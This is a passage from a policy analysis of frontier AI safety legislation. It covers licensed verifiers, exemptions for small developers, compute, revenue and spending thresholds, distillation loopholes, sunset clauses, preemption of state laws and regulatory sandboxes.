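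These provisions help only if the government also hires people who can question a verifier's methods. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit its tests, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology. An official who could not judge that plan would have little choice but to trust the applicant, as some FAA engineers trusted Boeing's figures.

Different verifiers could also reach different verdicts on similar models. Ball sees variety as an advantage because nobody yet knows which methods work best. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for all assessments.

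A developer could face separate audits in Illinois, Europe and Washington, covering many of the same questions. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements, after a check for gaps. That would save money, but any mistake in the original audit would carry over into California's system.

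## Exemptions for small developers, and where the line is drawn

Many of the costs of a safety law are the same for a developer with ten customers as for one with ten million. Each has to read the law, write a safety framework and set up a way to report incidents. Suppose these duties cost $3 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% of it on them, while a company with $10 million would spend 30%, which is probably more than its profit. Governments often exempt small firms for this reason, and frontier AI laws have thresholds for compute, revenue and spending that have a similar effect.

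### When an exemption saves more than it costs

Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), gives a simple test. A rule's cost has a fixed part, F, and a part that grows with the firm. Its benefit grows almost entirely with the firm, because a large factory emits more pollution than a small one and a large employer has more workers to protect. If the cost is F + a × size and the benefit is b × size, the rule costs more than it is worth for any firm where:

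size < F / (b − a)

Suppose a rule costs each firm $3 million plus 0.2 cents per dollar of revenue, and prevents 2.2 cents of harm per dollar of revenue. The cut-off for exemption is $150 million in revenue, which is the $3 million fixed cost divided by the net benefit of 2 cents per dollar. A firm with $500 million in revenue would pay $4 million to prevent $11 million of harm. A firm with $10 million would pay just over $3 million to prevent $220,000 of harm.

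Exemptions also have costs, because officials have to police the cut-off, firms have to work out whether they fall below it, and some firms rearrange their business to get below it. If these costs come to $500,000 per exempt firm, the best cut-off in the example falls to $125 million. If they exceed $3 million per exempt firm, the government should exempt nobody.

Most studies find that compliance costs weigh more on small firms, and the evidence is fairly good. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 workers spent $6,975 per employee complying with federal rules in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms. He warns that firms have a political reason to exaggerate such costs and that agencies have one to understate them. One exception is a 1986 study of pollution rules, which found no substantial advantage for large firms, possibly because regulators already exempted many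 small ones or left them alone.

Bradford rejects the argument, often made by politicians, that small firms should be exempt from a rule because it would close them. If a firm does more harm than it would cost to close it, closing it makes society better off. Small firms can also merge. Suppose five firms would each pay 100 to prevent 90 of harm. If they merged at a cost of 50 and could then comply for 350, they would pay 400 in total to prevent 450 of harm.

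### Four kinds of relief

Drafters do not have to choose between full duties and none:

| Relief | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | US disability law does not cover employers with fewer than 15 workers | Nobody checks the harm that exempt firms do |
| Lighter duties | The FRONTIER Act adds duties as a developer grows | Each level of duty has fixed costs of its own |
| Delayed duties | A developer that becomes "large" under the FRONTIER Act would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor | The risk continues during the delay |
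| Help with compliance | OSHA publishes a handbook for small businesses | Taxpayers bear part of the cost |

Help with compliance lowers the fixed cost while leaving the duty in place. For example, specialist companies sell standard pension plans to small American employers. These cost less than plans designed for a single employer because the seller spreads the cost of the design work over many clients. A government could similarly pay for a set of safety tests for developers to share. If the tests cost $1 million to develop and 20 developers used them, the cost per developer would be $50,000. Shared tests would do less to reduce costs that are specific to one model, such as the cost of having an expert try to break its safeguards.

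### French firms with 49 workers

France requires firms with 50 or more workers to create a works council and a health and safety committee, and to report detailed information about their staff to the labour ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this threshold costs the economy.

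The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. France, however, has unusually many firms with just under 50 workers, and the number drops sharply at 50. US data show no such bulge. Garicano and colleagues compared the French pattern with the smooth curve they would expect without the threshold, and concluded that the duties that begin at 50 workers act like a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 60 workers earning €40,000 each, that would be about €55,000 a year.

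In Garicano and colleagues' model, some productive firms stay at 49 workers to avoid the duties, and firms above the line hire fewer people than they otherwise would. This lowers wages, so small firms benefit from cheaper labour as well as the exemption. Workers lose the most. The estimated total loss is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the larger loss therefore comes from unemployment caused by rigid French wages, so legislators in other countries should not expect the same result.

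The bulge may also partly reflect false reporting. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that many French employers understate their workforce on tax documents, which carries no substantial penalty and can help them avoid the labour rules. A firm that reports 49 workers but employs 55 is breaking the law, but it has still grown past the threshold, so Askenazy and colleagues think the economic loss may be smaller than some studies claim. IPP's policy brief *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* calls for more direct checks on whether firms comply. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and say their results still hold, so the size of the loss remains in dispute, though both groups agree that firms respond to the threshold.

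AI developers are unlikely to respond much to a revenue threshold. Suppose a company earns just under $500 million, keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit and would pay $3 million a year for crossing the threshold. Another $15 million of revenue would cover that cost, so only a company expecting very little growth would hold back. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.01 × 10^26 and lose very little capability.

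An exemption can also move dangerous work to exempt firms. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly for this reason. For instance, a large AI developer might pay an independent start-up to run a risky experiment. US frontier laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, but they would not include the revenue of a supplier with separate owners.

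### Whether small AI developers can do little harm

The usual argument for exempting small firms is:

1. A rule has large fixed costs.
2. A small firm can do little harm.
3. Regulating a small firm therefore costs more than the harm it prevents.
4. Officials can identify small firms cheaply and accurately.
5. The government should therefore exempt them.

The legal scholar Richard Pierce disputes the second premise for business in general. He thinks small firms cause more than their share of the harms that regulation tries to prevent. Bradford replies that an exemption would still make sense for the very smallest firms, because they would pay the fixed cost while regulating them would bring almost no benefit.

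His reply assumes that harm approaches zero as the firm gets smaller. That assumption fails if drafters measure an AI company's size by revenue. Suppose a safety duty lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The duty is worth $10 million a year, which justifies a $3 million cost even at a company that has no revenue. Bradford himself recommends measuring size by whatever increases a rule's benefits, such as the amount of pollution a factory discharges. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is a model's capabilities.

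Training a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million in 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could not pay for that from sales, but it could use money from investors, so a company with few staff and low sales could still train a frontier model. If compute becomes much cheaper, small companies without large investments will be able to train such models too.

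In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists this among several techniques that preserve much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into one that takes 5 × 10^24, far below every threshold in current law. The company remains a frontier developer, but the duties attached to each frontier model do not cover the copy. If a rival made the copy instead, by paying to use the original, the rival might not be a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

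A two-person company can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards without training anything. Exempting small developers has little effect on this risk, because the legislature would have to regulate the company that publishes the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act does so to a limited extent. It lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, and would require any developer that substantially modifies a frontier model to publish a new report on its risks when deploying it.

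The second premise is therefore weak for frontier AI. It still holds for the thousands of small businesses that build products on someone else's model, and a threshold that exempts them avoids a lot of cost with little loss of safety.

Drafters can exclude those businesses only if they carefully define who has trained a model. The FRONTIER Act counts later modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether a start-up that spent $5,000 adapting an open-weight frontier model would have "trained" a frontier model itself. The last version of SB 1047 addressed this by covering an adapted model only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

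### The thresholds compared

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in a year, for the strictest duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
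| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | None |

Whether a model must meet both of two tests or only one matters as much as the thresholds themselves. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered any model that was either trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as such a model would in 2024. The performance test meant that the bill would still cover powerful models after training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. If the price of compute halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million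 and fall outside the final version, although it would be just as powerful.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act also covers only developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Each test counts the preceding 36 months and includes affiliates, and developers would have to check whether they meet both on the first day of every month. Spread over 36 months, the $50 million revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of California's threshold.

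The state and federal thresholds would cover different companies. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending each year would be large under the federal bill, because its revenue and AI spending would total $300 million and $1.2 billion over three years. It would not be large in California. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending each year would be large in California but not under the federal bill.

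Spending is harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but does not list the cost of answering customers' requests. A company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide the cost of the chips between the two. If it spent $1.5 billion on chips over three years, it would reach the $1 billion threshold if it attributed two-thirds of that to training, but not if it attributed half.

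### European relief for small and open-source developers

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one, but it is less rigid. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. The Commission can therefore cover a powerful distilled model, provided someone identifies it first. The fixed threshold in the US laws gives developers more certainty but leaves regulators less room to correct mistakes.

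The EU's AI Act does not require developers to prepare technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they release it under a free licence and publish its weights and architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption makes sense because outsiders can examine the model themselves. It does not apply to models with systemic risk, which people could misuse even if outsiders can inspect them.

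The AI Act also limits fines for small companies and simplifies their documentation for high-risk systems, and its preamble calls for simpler ways for them to meet the duties on general-purpose models. For the 2026 Omnibus, the law that amended the act, the Commission proposed extending several of the concessions on high-risk systems to companies with fewer than 750 employees. None of these concessions removes the presumption of systemic risk for a small company's model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

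### A laboratory with $2 billion and no revenue

Suppose a laboratory raises $2 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Such a company is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reportedly raised about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 without a product on sale.

| Law or proposal | Position of the laboratory |
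|---|---|
| California | A frontier developer, but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework |
| New York and Illinois | Below the same revenue threshold |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have a model with systemic risk, with full duties, if it offers the model in Europe |
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier developer, but not a large one, however much it spends |
| SB 1047, final version | Covered if training cost more than $100 million |

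The American laws place lighter requirements on the laboratory because its investment does not count as revenue. The $3 million compliance cost would be 0.15% of its funds, a smaller share than it would be of revenue for a company at California's threshold. The fixed-cost argument therefore gives no reason to exempt the laboratory.

The laboratory would still have the FRONTIER Act's basic reporting duties, and the government could suspend its model in an emergency. But according to Rep. Trahan's office, the report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys it, so a laboratory that used its model only internally would not have to publish anything. It would also be exempt from the duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use, which applies only to large developers. The Hugging Face breach came from this kind of internal use, though at a company with plenty of revenue.

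California's law has a similar gap. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic information about each model it releases and report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

A revenue test uses a figure that accountants already measure and that gives a rough idea of how many people use a company's products. It therefore works reasonably well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but poorly for a catastrophe that could start with one stolen model or one internal experiment.

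Congress could close most of the gap in the federal bill by removing the revenue test for large developers and keeping the $1 billion spending test. The laboratory would then become a large developer once it had spent half its money. Any company affected would have spent at least $1 billion, so the $3 million yearly cost would be at most 0.3% of what it had spent. The Under Secretary could not make this change, because the bill allows officials only to raise the thresholds.

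### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's reliance on cost and compute. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's danger depends on what it can do and where people use it.
2. Small, specialised models may become as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.
3. A law that covers only the largest models would miss them.
4. The public would then have a "false sense of security".
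5. The law would meanwhile burden large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

The second premise is plausible, and the laws passed since then have not dealt with it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousand times lower than for general models. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent threshold and covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A specialised biology model would therefore fall outside the bill even if its developer used 10^27 operations to train it.

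But a law's failure to cover dangerous small models does not justify vetoing it, because legislators can add a rule for them. Newsom's veto left both large and small models without the bill's protections. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

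The fifth premise is a version of the argument for regulating uses instead of models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if developers build unsafe systems, governments cannot enforce restrictions on how people use them.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and asked for a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds one for revenue. The two positions are compatible, though he may have changed his mind about size. A badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

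### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that training compute is a poor test, but they would keep a size threshold and apply it to the company. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, whatever the size of the models they train. The laboratory with $2 billion would be covered if it spent $1.1 billion in one year, but not if it spread the $2 billion evenly over three years.

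Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute no longer tracks capability well. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had more time to think, and that extra thinking does not add to training compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

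Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers now use AI models to generate some of their training data, and training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the final run, 2 × 10^25 to generate data and 1 × 10^25 in a failed attempt. Its total could range from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, depending on what the law includes. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

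*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* views compute more favorably. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply, and inspectors can verify it fairly easily. The paper accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Compute may still be accurate enough for a threshold that only decides who must test and report.

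Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that many dangers come from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage its security, or a foreign government might steal a method for training powerful models cheaply. A developer might also connect a capable agent that knows little biology to a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen, even if neither is very dangerous alone. Duties limited to individual models would miss these problems, but company-wide duties could cover security, staff and internal projects together.

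Supporters of company-wide duties compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it usually does not become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed. A company-wide duty would also avoid disputes about when an updated model counts as new. A developer could report at regular intervals, and before any major decision, on any dangerous abilities it had found, instead of filing a report for each model.

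Proponents of the $1 billion threshold acknowledge that a company could split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent that much. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for separate companies that share research and investors.

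The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation alone would then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the most advanced companies would still need supervision because their systems would have new and less understood abilities.

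Their sample law brings back some of the difficulty they want to avoid, because it defines the relevant research partly by whether the company aims to match or exceed typical human reasoning across many fields. Lawyers could dispute that aim as easily as engineers dispute operations. A company that makes both chatbots and self-driving cars would also have to decide which salaries and chips to count toward that research.

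Maldonado instead wants Congress to direct a federal AI standards centre to develop, in consultation with industry, a definition based on the abilities that create catastrophic risk. This definition would include distilled models and small laboratories' models if they had those abilities. But developers would have to test their models before they knew whether the law applied, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give them a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A law could avoid that incentive by using compute or spending to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what further precautions they must take.

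## Sunset clauses and temporary rules

Legislators who doubt that a threshold or duty will still make sense in five years can add a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. This shifts the burden of gathering votes from opponents, who would have to repeal a permanent law, to supporters.

### How expiry changes the votes needed

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. Opponents of a permanent law therefore need 60 votes to repeal it, so 41 supporters can save it. Supporters of a temporary law need 60 votes to renew it. A law with 41 to 59 supporters therefore survives if it is permanent but lapses if it is temporary. With 56 seats in the next Senate, the Democrats could block the repeal of a frontier AI law, but they would need Republican votes to renew one.

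The 1994 US federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset clause. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The ban lapsed that September, although a majority of senators had voted to extend it.

The effect of expiry also depends on what expires:

| What expires | AI example | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
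| A statute or its main duties | The audit duties in the June 2026 House draft | Developers no longer have the duty |
| A single power or order | An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | The government can no longer restrict the model under that order |
| Preemption | The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 | States can regulate again |
| A waiver | An exemption under Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act | The company must follow the ordinary rule again |

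The end date in a temporary bill can favour companies or work against them, depending on what expires. Companies face fewer restrictions when duties or powers expire, but more when preemption or a waiver expires.

### What Congress could learn before the date

The case for a temporary frontier law runs as follows:

1. Legislators know too little about frontier AI to write a good permanent law.
2. They will know much more by the expiry date.
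3. They will use that knowledge to decide whether to renew the law.
4. If they get it wrong, losing a useful law costs less than keeping a useless one.
5. They should therefore make the law expire.

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can gather information while a law is in force before deciding whether to renew it. They also keep more control than they would by giving an agency permanent powers. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. An experimental law applies to a limited group for a limited time, and officials compare the results with what happens elsewhere before extending it. A sunset clause usually covers everyone at once, so there is no comparison group.

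Short sunset periods are a serious limitation for frontier AI laws meant to prevent rare catastrophes. If a law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of two years without one rises only from 98% to 99%. After two years without a catastrophe, Congress would know almost nothing about whether the law had worked, while companies could report what it had cost them. Even ten years was too short to judge the federal assault weapons ban. In a 2004 evaluation, the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that the ban's effects on gun violence might be too small to measure reliably, partly because people could keep the weapons they already owned.

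Congress could still learn how the law operated, including how many incidents developers reported and whether auditors found problems that the developers had missed. This information would help Congress improve the law, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether to have one at all.

A short term can also prevent the law from working well enough to be judged. Suppose a private verifier has to spend $30 million on staff and secure facilities before it can take a client. To recover that money while the legal duty to hire verifiers is in force, the verifier would have to earn $15 million a year above its running costs if the duty lasts two years, but only $3 million a year if it lasts ten. Verifiers that doubt the law will be renewed may stay small or never open, and the deadline would then have helped cause the failed market that Congress sees.

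### What legislatures have done at the deadline

American states have the longest experience with scheduled expiry. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close on set dates unless legislators renewed them. By 1981, 36 states had similar laws. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies.

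Texas kept its system, and by its Sunset Advisory Commission's own count, the state has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 more. This is probably partly because the commission has permanent staff who study each agency before legislators vote. But when everyone needs a renewal bill to pass, politicians can hold it up to demand something unrelated. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, nearly closed because politicians held up its renewal in a dispute about property taxes and transgender people's use of public toilets, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

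Congress has usually renewed surveillance powers that were due to expire. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were set to end in 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, including section 215, which let the government obtain business records. It also renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

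The deadline did matter once the public knew what section 215 was used for. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Earlier renewals had not ended this collection, because few people outside the government knew about it. Section 215 lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored it only after ending the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to use information, but they have to get that information some other way.

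The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed even though it had wide support. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information with each other and with the government about computer attacks. In September 2025 a House committee unanimously approved a ten-year renewal, but the full Congress had not acted when the law expired at the end of the month. A spending bill included a short extension, but that bill failed in a dispute over health insurance subsidies. Congress revived the law six weeks after it lapsed, at first only until 30 January 2026.

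Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were among the obstacles to a long-term renewal. Nobody seems to have traced a successful attack to the six-week gap, but companies that shared less information would have had trouble telling what they had missed.

A US chemical security programme required high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists and let officials inspect those sites. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

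### The cost of a wrongful lapse

Whether letting a law lapse is the cheaper mistake depends on how much the law costs to comply with. Suppose an audit law costs companies $100 million a year and either does nothing or cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $500 million a year. Keeping a useless law would then waste $100 million a year, while losing a useful one would cost the public $400 million a year, net of compliance costs. If both mistakes last equally long, expiry is the better default only if the law is more than 80% likely to be useless.

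Supporters of sunset clauses can reply that useless laws can survive for decades because nobody bothers to repeal them, while a legislature may quickly restore a law that people miss. If a useless audit law would last 40 years and a useful one would be gone for only two, expiry becomes the better default once the chance of uselessness exceeds about 17%. This is a fair point about ordinary regulation, but the chemical programme shows that a useful law can stay lapsed for years.

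A catastrophe during the gap would also be permanent, and Congress cannot backdate a safety test for a model that a developer has already released. It can undo some other lapses, such as those in the research tax credit, which it extended 16 times between 1981 and 2015. It often did so after the credit had lapsed, and usually backdated the extension so that companies still got their money.

An end date is valuable protection when a law imposes heavy restrictions. If a licensing scheme delays useful models, the lost benefits can exceed the harm it prevents. Sunset clauses therefore suit powers to halt development better than duties to report incidents, which do little harm if kept by mistake. Even light duties may need an end date to pass, because some legislators will vote for a temporary law but not a permanent one, and a few years of reporting may be better than none.

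### The ten-year moratorium

The first big fight in Congress over temporary AI rules was about preempting state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. The provision set no federal safety duties to replace the state laws.

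Senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. That margin overstates opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted for removal once the provision was certain to fail.

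The moratorium's end date did little to reassure its opponents. If Congress had passed it and then done nothing more, states could not have acted on frontier models until 2035, and no federal law would have filled the gap. The White House has since pursued preemption by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July, none of which is a statute.

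The economic benefit of a freeze also depends on its length. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Even on those assumptions, a three-year freeze would bring a much smaller gain, because it would end well before 2035.

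### Three-year limits in the Great American AI Act

Under the June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the transparency duties, the IVO assessments and the ban on state regulation of model development would all end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The same limit would apply to the Commerce Department's power to write rules under the transparency section and to the section giving its Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis.

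Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the pairing and the short term as an attempt to make the trade politically workable. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it would keep Congress engaged as the technology evolved (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

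The duties would have had much less than three years to work. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, the main dates would have been:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | States lose the power to regulate model development; developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for the government to open a channel for incident reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have a safety framework and an IVO; first official reports to Congress are due |
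| 1 January 2029 | Second reports are due |
| 1 January 2030 | Third reports are due; the duties and preemption expire |

Congress would have had at most two years of experience with safety frameworks, and the third set of reports could have arrived on the day the law ended. The reports on incidents would have contained only anonymised, aggregated information. Given the history of section 215, legislators would probably have needed more detail to make an informed decision on renewal.

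The expiry date would also have affected other parts of the draft. The draft required developers and IVOs to keep assessment records for five years, but that duty would have ended after three. The IVOs' protection from lawsuits was also in an expiring section, so a verifier sued in 2031 over an assessment from 2029 could not have been sure that the protection still applied. It is clearer that fines would have survived, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before it expired. The draft's whistleblower protection had no end date, but it covered reports of violations of federal law, and after three years there would have been fewer federal AI duties to violate.

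Preemption was also broader than the federal duties. States could not have regulated the development of any AI model, while most of the federal duties applied only to large frontier developers. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The transparency section contained no equivalent duty, so Californians would have lost that information for three years.

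Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, predicting that companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. Keith reports that one of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If he is right, three years is also a long time to leave federal audit duties unchanged.

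### If Congress does nothing

| What the law makes temporary | Who regulates frontier safety after the date | Who then needs new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and preemption (June draft) | States that have frontier laws | Supporters of federal duties and supporters of preemption |
| Duties only | Nobody | Supporters of federal duties |
| Preemption only | Washington and the states | Supporters of preemption |
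| Neither (July FRONTIER Act) | Washington | Anyone who wants a change |

If both had expired under the June draft, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably have come back into force without a new vote, unless the states had repealed them. The Supreme Court held in a similar case, *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), that a Louisiana insolvency law revived when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy law that had suspended it. But the revived AI laws would have been several years old, because the draft also barred states from passing new ones during the freeze. Developers would have lost their federal IVOs, and of the three states only Illinois would have required an outside audit.

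If the single national standard and the federal audits expire together, the companies that want the standard and the people who want the audits both have a reason to negotiate. The pressure is weaker on whichever side prefers the rules that would then apply. For example, a developer that finds California's disclosure rules easier than a federal IVO can refuse every compromise and wait for the expiry date.

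If the federal duties expire but preemption does not, companies that dislike regulation need only block renewal of the duties. States would still be unable to act, so developers would have no federal or state duties on frontier safety. This is the most dangerous combination, and it could arise by accident if Congress renewed preemption in a spending bill and left the duties for later.

If preemption alone expires, federal duties continue and states regain their powers. Companies would then have to ask Congress for an extension, and supporters of stricter rules could demand improvements in return. Developers might face overlapping state and federal rules until the two sides agreed.

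The July FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year limits, so neither its duties nor its preemption clause has an end date. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act would permanently restrict what states can do. He added that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop.

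The dates in the July text support him. Large developers would have a year to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, and the duty to retain an IVO would start even later. States could therefore lose the power to enforce their transparency laws a year before the main federal duties began. Congress could fix this without a sunset clause by delaying preemption on each subject until the matching federal duty took effect.

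Under Trahan's November summary, states could keep stricter rules, which would remove much of the problem. If the federal duties ended but this preemption remained, almost any state safety law would be stricter than the federal requirement, so states could fill the gap. Courts might still have to decide which of two very different laws protects people more.

### Emergency orders that lapse

The July text does put time limits on its strongest power, which is to suspend a model. A provisional emergency order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew it only with a new finding that the model still posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This fits the cost argument for expiry, since wrongly suspending a major model could cause large losses for its developer and users.

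The timetable is tight, though. Under the U.S. House text, a developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A department that missed the deadline would have to let the developer resume, even if the danger remained. Congress could reduce this risk by providing for an automatic extension of a week or two whenever a hearing ran late.

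### Regulatory sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or with help in following them. The time limit protects the public here, because the ordinary rules return if nobody renews the arrangement.

In 2016 Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox for new financial products. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it and were about 50% more likely to raise any capital. Firms entered in successive groups, which allowed a stronger comparison than a simple before-and-after one. But the regulator chose firms it thought promising, and more investment does not show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

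Ranchordás later criticised sandboxes for weak methods. If a regulator picks unusual firms and has no plan for measuring the results, it cannot tell whether a relaxed rule would work for everyone.

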